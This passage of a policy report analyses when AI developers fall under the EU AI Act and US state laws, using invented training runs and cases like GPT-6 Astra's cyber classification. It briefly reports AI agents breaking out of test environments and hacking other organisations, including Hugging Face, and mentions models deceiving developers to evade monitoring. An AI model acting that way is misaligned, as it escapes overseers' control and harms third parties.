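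The study gives inconsistent timings for the fourth point. Its table puts it days to two weeks before training. According to the executive summary, developers would typically be certain enough about one to three weeks before training, but the summary recommends a first notification when they finalise the allocation of compute, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". If "days" means at least two days, the invented developer would know of the crossing somewhere between day -28 and day -2, and its deadline would fall between day -14 and day 12. By day 12, the run would already have used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold.

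These lead times are a rough guide, but the duty under Article 52 depends on what a particular company knows. A regulator that suspected a late notification would look for evidence such as a signed budget or a chip reservation. The invented company's decision on day -14 fits two of the study's three ranges, but that would be no defence if its managers had approved the run a month earlier.

The right point also depends on how far a developer plans to exceed the threshold. The six points show how accurately it can estimate its total compute, but the law only requires it to know that the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Even if the invented developer's design-stage estimate were five times too high, the model would still reach about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company could foresee the crossing one to three months before training if it had already decided to go ahead. A developer that planned 1.2 ×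 10^25 FLOP might not be sure until the run was well under way.

An early notification contains little information about risk, so Erben and colleagues suggest notifying in stages, first before training, then in more detail when training ends, and again when the model is final. The first notice would describe the chips, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the main milestones. This is more than the Commission asks for in its guidelines, and it would let the regulator check the estimate with the hardware formula. In the invented case, the first two notices would come around day 0 and day 60. The third would have no clear date, because the company could keep changing the model before and after its release on day 150.

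Continuous training makes the fourth point harder to apply. If a company has a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and commits to adding 2 × 10^23 FLOP every month indefinitely, it knows that the model will reach 10^25 FLOP in ten months. Erben and colleagues would require a company to notify when it commits to training that it expects to cross the threshold "within a defined time-frame", but they do not say how long that should be. If the time-frame were six months, this company would notify after about four months. If it were a year, the company would notify immediately.

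### Research models, internal use and abandoned runs

The Act may not yet apply to a model when the Commission expects to be notified of it. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It also defines a provider as someone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. Under a literal reading, the hypothetical developer has no general-purpose model and is not a provider until it releases the model on day 150. It would then have until day 164 to notify the Commission, whereas the Commission's reading requires notification by day 0.

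Other parts of the Act support the Commission's reading. Recital 112 says that developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, which would have little relevance if no notification were due until release. Recitals 114 and 115 call for risk mitigation and security throughout a model's lifecycle. But recitals cannot override an article, and the words "becomes known that it will be met" still have some meaning under the literal reading, because a company can keep training a model that is already on the market and foresee that it will cross the threshold later.

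The Commission's guidelines do not address this conflict directly, but one passage suggests an answer. The Commission expected companies that were training or planning a model with systemic risk in August 2025 to notify it if they intended to put the model on the market. On this view, the exclusion covers models that a company builds only for research, while a model that it intends to put on the market is subject to the Act from the start. This seems the better reading, because early notification would otherwise never apply to a new model.

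The drawback is that the duty then depends on a company's intentions, which outsiders cannot see and which may change. If the invented company trained its model purely for research and decided on day 100 to sell it, it would have to notify by day 114. The guidelines do not make clear whether the security duties would apply only from day 100 or would have applied since day 3.

Internal use can also count as putting a model on the market. The Commission's list of examples, which builds on recital 97, includes a model that a company uses for internal processes if these are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect people's rights in the EU. If the invented company's staff use the model from day 75 to run a service for European customers, the model could be on the market 75 days before its release. If they use it only to design better models, it is probably not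 on the market yet, even though that use may be among the most important for safety.

Many cases fall in between. If a company uses a model to write the software for its commercial products, for example, it is debatable whether the model is "essential" to them. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, which does not obviously cover a company using its own model. The Court of Justice might therefore read the law more narrowly than the Commission does.

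The law is clearer once a company gives anyone else access to a model. The model counts as on the market when the company first supplies it to another business in the EU, even for free. Copying it onto one customer's computers is enough. A limited release like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a few partners, would therefore count if one of them used it in the EU. A release only in the United States does not count. A developer can also explicitly exclude use in the EU, and a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider itself.

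The Commission's reading also applies to runs that a company later abandons. If the invented developer gives up on day 40, it should still have notified by day 0 and met the systemic-risk duties from day 3, because it intended to sell the model until day 40. If it cancels the project on day -1, it may already have notified the Commission of a model that will never exist. The guidelines describe no procedure for withdrawing a notification. On the literal reading, the project would not have come under the Act in either case.

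OpenAI's duties for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved before release, could depend on which reading applies. If OpenAI intended to offer the model in the EU, the Commission's reading would have required it to give notification of any new training run above 10^25 FLOP and to assess risks during development. The literal reading would exempt a separate new model that never went on sale, however dangerous it was. If GPT-6.1 was a further version of GPT-6 Astra, the research exclusion would matter less, because the Commission treats later versions from the same company as part of the same model.

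### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also evaluate models that have not yet been released. That assumes the Commission's view that the Act already applies to them.

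Companies have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, if the company offered it in the EU before August 2025. The extension covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a much-improved version of an old model seems to be covered too.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries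 of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties.

The dispute over research became practical during the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office requested information from both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

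*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

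Bloomberg's sources acknowledged that the Act exempts research, but said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is strongest for a model already on the market or a new version of one. For a new model that nobody outside the company had used, the Commission would need to defend its view that the duties begin before release.

None of this has tested the notification deadline. The reported questions concern security, incidents and training data, not whether a company notified late or miscalculated its compute. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

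### Whether the threshold has changed

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears unchanged. The Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, without amending the AI Act. The EU did amend the Act in July 2026, but mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned. The guidelines also seem unchanged. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the original July 2025 text.

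Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would prefer the regulator to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. For the invented run, the systemic-risk duties would then start on day 29 instead of day 3. The notification deadline would remain day 0, because the company knows on day -14 that the model will pass the higher threshold too. A developer planning a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify, unless the Commission designated its model for other reasons.

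They also consider a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, such as a tenth of that run's compute. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the invented run passes on day 15. Such a threshold would keep pace with the technology but make planning harder. A company would have to predict its competitors' compute as well as its own, because a new record during its run could raise the threshold above its model's total.

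## When a developer becomes covered in United States law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They can cover a company from the first day of training, but many of the duties begin only when the company uses or releases the model, and the most demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU's two-week rule can require a company to notify the government of a planned training run, but as of December 2026 no US law does.

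### Federal reporting of planned runs

The United States briefly had a federal policy that covered planned training. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or showed an intent to do so. The reports had to cover "ongoing or planned activities" in training, how companies protected model weights, and the results of safety tests.

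In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to put this into practice. A company would have had to report each quarter if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. The first invented developer would have come under the rule by day -14, when it decided on its run. Because reports would have been quarterly, the department might have heard about the run only after pre-training ended on day 60.

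The proposed threshold applied to a single training run, not to a model's total training compute. On a plain reading, the third hypothetical developer would never have had to report its training, because no single stage passed 10^26.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never issued a final rule.

### SB 1047's duties before training

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely before they began its initial training. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

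The invented developer would have needed all of this by day 0. The bill also required a company to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. For the invented run, that assessment would have been due by day 75.

These duties depended on a forecast, because a developer had to act before performing any of the operations that would bring its model under the bill. SB 53, which followed the governor's veto, dropped the pre-training duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes it as focused on deployment.

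### Who is a frontier developer in California

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

Intended compute therefore counts, but only once training has started. On day -14, the invented developer intends to use 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP but has not started training. It meets both conditions on day 0, when training starts.

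Coverage can end if the company drops its plan to use more than 10^26 operations before it has used that many. If it cancels the run on day 10, at about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it has not passed the threshold and no longer intends to. If it cancels on day 40, at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, it has already passed it. SB 53 sets no end date, so the company remains a frontier developer even if it never finishes a model. A company that plans to use 9 × 10^25 FLOP and goes over becomes a frontier developer when it decides to continue past 10^26, or when the run passes that level unplanned.

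The definition of a frontier model is harder to apply on day 0, because it refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the hypothetical developer has no such model until day 29. A court would probably still count the unfinished model when deciding who is a frontier developer. On a strictly literal reading, the developer would not yet have initiated the training of a frontier model, but the words about initiated training and intended compute would then have almost no effect.

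An unfinished model is less certain to count for the duties that concern frontier models. For example, developers must report critical safety incidents. These include a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If a checkpoint did this on day 20, at 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could argue that it did not have a frontier model yet, but that argument would no longer work on day 30.

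### What California adds to the total

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

The third hypothetical developer's total compute passes 10^26 operations only during its second round of post-training, after the model's release. The company becomes a frontier developer slightly earlier, when it decides to run that round, because it has already started training the model and now intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold.

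SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. The second hypothetical developer's model passes 10^26 operations only if the total includes the operations that generated its private training data. The law lists what the total "shall include" but does not say the list is complete, so a company could defend either counting those operations or leaving them out.

If one company modifies another's model, the result may be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose the third developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company uses a further 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which appears to make the modified model a frontier model. But whether someone is a frontier developer depends on the computing power that person has used or intends to use, and neither company has reached 10^26 FLOP by itself.

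### Which duties begin at each stage

California imposes some duties on every frontier developer and others only on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

| Stage | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of training | Protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, give staff an anonymous reporting channel |
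| Internal use | No further duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| Deployment | Publish basic facts about the model | Publish summaries of risk assessments |

The whistleblower rules avoid the uncertainty about unfinished models because they refer to risks from a "foundation model", a broader term with no compute threshold. They can therefore protect an employee who raises concerns on day 1.

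A large developer's framework has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, and decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company can still face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so the protection of early checkpoints depends largely on what the company has promised.

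A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It normally does this every three months, but it can set another reasonable schedule. If the invented developer completes an assessment on day 75 and reports three months later, the summary arrives around day 165, after the model's release.

The summaries of internal-use risk assessments that developers send to California are exempt from the state's public records law. The public report is due only at deployment, so there may be no public record of a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so it did not have to publish a report on that model, although any assessment of risks from its internal use would still belong in a summary to the state.

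Under SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview probably counted, because the partners received the model to use for cyber defence.

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A substantially modified version needs a new report. Each large developer explains in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to require one.

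### New York's amended RAISE Act

Law firms' summaries of New York's amended RAISE Act leave it unclear whether starting a training run is enough for a developer to be covered. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also includes anyone who has started training one.

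The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms the second version. It uses California's definition word for word, including the reference to intended compute and the cumulative count. The hypothetical developer is therefore covered from day 0, and the uncertainty about its unfinished model remains.

From January 1, 2027, New York also requires a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. "Develop" seems to include training, so a company that trains in New York would need to have filed by the day training starts.

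The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models or their compute. A company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. One filing could therefore cover several training runs, and New York would know who develops frontier models but not when a run begins.

The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California, New York requires a large developer to get the state's agreement if it wants to report on internal use at intervals other than three months.

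The office that administers New York's act can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, which might allow it to ask for notice of large runs. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and must take into account how early a company can tell whether the law will cover it and whether outsiders can check this.

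### Illinois SB 315

Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require yearly independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with computing power that meets the 10^26 specification. The definition does not mention intended compute.

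The hypothetical developer could argue that it becomes covered only on day 29, when its computing power meets the specification, and that Illinois deliberately left out California's words about intention. Day 0 is probably the better reading, since a person who has only initiated training has rarely used 10^26 operations. A company that wanted certainty would have to plan for day 0.

The different wording also affects companies that modify other people's models. California's definition depends on how much compute the person has used. Illinois's depends on whether the person trains a frontier model with enough computing power, and the total includes the original run. A company that adds a small amount of training to a published model above 10^26 operations could therefore be a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California. A court might avoid this surprising result for a small company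 by counting only the company's own operations.

Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower provisions apply from January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The text gives no separate starting date for the transparency report. In 2027 a large developer may therefore have to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework, though most such companies will already have one for California.

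### The invented run under each law

The next table assumes that every law and proposal is fully in force, and that the first hypothetical developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, operates in all three states, and has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Law or proposal | Covered from | What the developer must do, by day |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal rule | -14 | Report at the next quarterly deadline |
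| SB 1047 | Before 0 | Safety protocol, security and shutdown by 0; assessment of critical harm by 75 |
| SB 53 | 0 | Framework and whistleblower rules from 0; transparency report by 150; first summary on internal use around 165 |
| Amended RAISE Act | 0 | Disclosure statement by 0; framework from 0; transparency report by 150; first summary on internal use around 165 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 0, or 29 on the narrower reading | Disclosure statement, framework and whistleblower rules from the date of coverage; first audit duty 90 days later; transparency report by 150; first summary on internal use around 165 |

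All three state laws would cover a company before day 0 if it had already trained a frontier model. The company would also already need its framework and, in New York and Illinois, its disclosure statement.

### The revenue condition and new companies

The revenue condition can delay the main duties by a year or more for a new company whose first run is very large. Suppose such a company starts the invented run on March 1, 2027, with investors' money and no revenue. At $2 per chip-hour, the 60 days of pre-training cost $288 million. The run passes 10^26 FLOP on March 30, staff begin using the model on May 15, and the company releases it on July 29.

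The company is a frontier developer from March 1 in California and New York, and probably in Illinois. But it does not need a framework or have to send summaries on internal use. When it releases the model, it has to publish the basic facts but nothing about its risk assessments.

If the model brings in $900 million by the end of 2027, the company becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, ten months after training began and five months after release. The first Illinois audit duty begins 90 days later, on March 31. If sales reach only $400 million in 2027, the main duties do not apply to the company in 2028, however much it earns that year.

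A developer whose revenue falls to $450 million stops counting as a large developer the following January, even if it still runs the same models. A new company that belongs to a large corporation counts as large immediately, because the laws add together the revenue of all companies under common control. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

California's legislators widened the exception for smaller companies while considering SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and let companies below it provide a simpler transparency report. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this could require further legislation.

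Sparing small startups is a weak reason to exempt a company that has just spent $288 million on one training run. A rule could avoid the delay in coverage by counting a company as large if it meets either a revenue test or a spending test, but the spending test would bring back the problems of measuring cost.

### Penalties

The state laws reserve their main civil penalties for large frontier developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the limits before the amendment as $10 million and $30 million. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same limits as New York's amended law.

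A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces none of these penalties. In California, an employee can still sue such a company for retaliation.

The penalties are small compared with the cost of training. In New York, a developer can owe $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty would total $60,000 over the 60 days of pre-training in the invented run, whose chips cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. New York could also seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing document. Under SB 1047, some first violations could have cost up to 10% of the cost of the computing, which would be $28.8 million for this run.

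### Has any model passed 10^26?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current foundation model meets the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above the threshold and estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The Brookings explainer is almost certainly wrong. Grok-3 would still be above the threshold if Epoch AI's figure for it were four times too high. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is within a factor of five of the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate. The explainer also counts five to eight companies as subject to SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company can be covered before it has a finished model, but not if its largest planned training run is hundreds of times below the threshold.

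The mistake was possible because none of the three state laws requires a developer to publish a model's training compute or report it to the state, so outsiders have no official figure to consult. Each company calculates its own total and decides whether the law applies. An outsider can contest that decision with some confidence for a model like Grok-3, but could not tell whether it was right for Claude Opus 4, whose estimated training compute ranges from below the threshold to above it.

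From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will help a little in identifying who is covered. A listing will suggest that the company considers itself covered, but it will not show which model passed 10^26 operations or when. A company could be missing from a list because it has no frontier model, has too little revenue, does no relevant business in the state or has broken the law.

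### Federal law and pre-emption in December 2026

A federal law could replace these state laws, but Congress has not passed one. Keith (2026) reported on December 2, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists three main attempts. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about pre-emption. None of these is a statute, and companies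 cannot rely on them to treat SB 53 as void.

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would cover most of what the three state laws require. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Trahan's office as expecting the state frontier laws to be "federalized".

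Trahan changed her position in November, after Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Her new outline would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. She has not released the full revised text, so it is not yet clear whether a developer would become covered when it plans a training run, starts one or finishes a model. If federal coverage began after the first day of training, a state with an earlier date could argue that its date was more protective and should survive.

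Other states may copy these thresholds in the meantime. Utah's HB 286 combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that the bill's sponsor plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

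## Testing for a capability before the model is finished

The largest AI companies have safety policies with thresholds for what a model can do, such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help. Crossings of these thresholds are harder to date than crossings of a compute threshold. Developers can forecast a run's total compute, which only rises, but they have to measure a capability on a working model, and the score depends on how they run the test. Scores can also fall, because further training may weaken a skill that an earlier checkpoint had. (GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.)

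### What "reached" can mean

A company that promises to act when a model "reaches" a capability has to decide which test results count. On the broadest reading, the model reaches the capability if a single checkpoint shows it, with whatever tools and however much computation the tester provides. On the narrowest, only the released version counts, tested with the settings and safeguards that users get.

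OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, gets different results under the two readings. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests abstract reasoning, ran a preview of o3 on its first set of ARC-AGI puzzles. The preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version adapted for products. It scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. With a threshold of 70%, o3 crossed in December if a preview counts, but the released version did not cross on either setting. The version and the amount of computation both changed, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

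Later checkpoints can also do better. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview the same network-attack test. The earlier one finished 3 of 10 attempts and the later one 6 of 10. Both had the capability if a single success is enough, but only the later one did if a model has to succeed at least half the time. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the checkpoints differed. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the split would have been at least this uneven 37% of the time.

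A rule that accepts a single success also needs a limit on attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred.

The software around a model can change the score more than a new checkpoint does. Testers call this software a harness. It controls which tools the model can use and what the model remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC-AGI-3, a newer ARC Prize test, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model has to work out. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for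 GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With a threshold of 50%, Astra would cross it at three of the six settings in the standard harness and at all six with the adapter. More reasoning doesn't always help. In the standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, so a tester who tries only one setting can easily miss the best result.

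ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had already argued for the second approach in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two of its researchers, describes raising GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games by keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. The researchers point out that customers already get both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. If so, 99.9% is the better guide to the Astra that users get, and the narrow reading gives the higher score here, although it gave the lower one with o3.

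GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved without further training. If a rule had set a threshold of 30% on the public games, the model would have crossed it when someone tested it with two settings changed. The rule's author would have to decide whether the model crossed the threshold on the day of that test or on the day OpenAI finished training it, since it could already reach that score with those settings.

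### When companies have to test

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company safety policies with capability thresholds in 2023. Under the policies that its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, companies typically test models during training, before deployment and after deployment.

The early policies tied these tests to increases in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. OpenAI's draft of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

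Suppose the first invented developer last tested a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and has not improved its algorithms since. With OpenAI's interval, it would test its new run on days 12, 24 and 47. With Anthropic's, it would test on day 24, and with Google DeepMind's, on day 35. Such a schedule is easy to check against compute records. But post-training can add a skill using little compute, and a better harness can reveal a skill without any further training, so the schedule also needs a time-based condition.

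Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on regular "early warning" tests. Their alert level is low enough to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create new ways. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

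OpenAI therefore uses something close to a final-model definition for High and a first-crossing definition for Critical. If the invented model reaches High on day 40, the developer has until it releases the model on day 150 to put safeguards in place. If the model reaches Critical on day 40, the safeguards are due that day, which is possible only if the developer has prepared them beforehand.

These duties do not depend on how many operations it took to train a model. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models defined in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, whose definitions do depend on operation counts. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, to those it uses internally. A model in training can therefore be subject to these duties before it comes under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

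### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for a Critical capability in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

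On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

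OpenAI took precautions before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it covers. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra's test results and partly to secure its research systems after an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

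According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified Astra as Critical on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

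This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but the threshold refers to "many" systems, and the published account describes only a few. OpenAI judged for itself whether those were enough to classify its own model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) bases its report of the classification on a company briefing.

OpenAI began giving Astra to some organisations on September 3, with wider access to follow over the next few days, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. In this case, there are several possible dates for a single threshold crossing.

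| What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint has the capability | Unknown, before September 1 |
| The developer cannot rule it out | August 6, announced August 7 |
| The developer concludes that the model has it | September 1 |
| A model with the underlying capability is released | September 3 |
| Ordinary users can use the capability | Not at release, if the safeguards work |

The last row depends on the safeguards because OpenAI measured Astra with the access it grants to selected cybersecurity users. The version for everyone else has the same underlying skill but should refuse to use it for attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, and OpenAI also runs further filters. Whether the version that most users get crosses a threshold would therefore depend on how hard they try to bypass the safeguards.

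The 26 days between "cannot rule out" and the classification also mattered for training. On August 28, once new security requirements were in place, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement-learning run it had been holding back. The confirmed classification came four days later, so requirements that depended on it would have come too late for the restart.

### Ten tests and a false crossing

Every additional test gives a first-crossing definition another chance to be wrong. Suppose the invented developer tests a checkpoint every six days, ten times in the 60 days of pre-training. Its model never reaches the dangerous level, but each test has a 5% chance of indicating that it has. The chance that one test is correctly negative is 95%, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false crossing is

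1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

A single test of the finished model would carry a 5% risk. The risks differ because later negative results can't undo a crossing when the rule requires only one checkpoint to cross the threshold.

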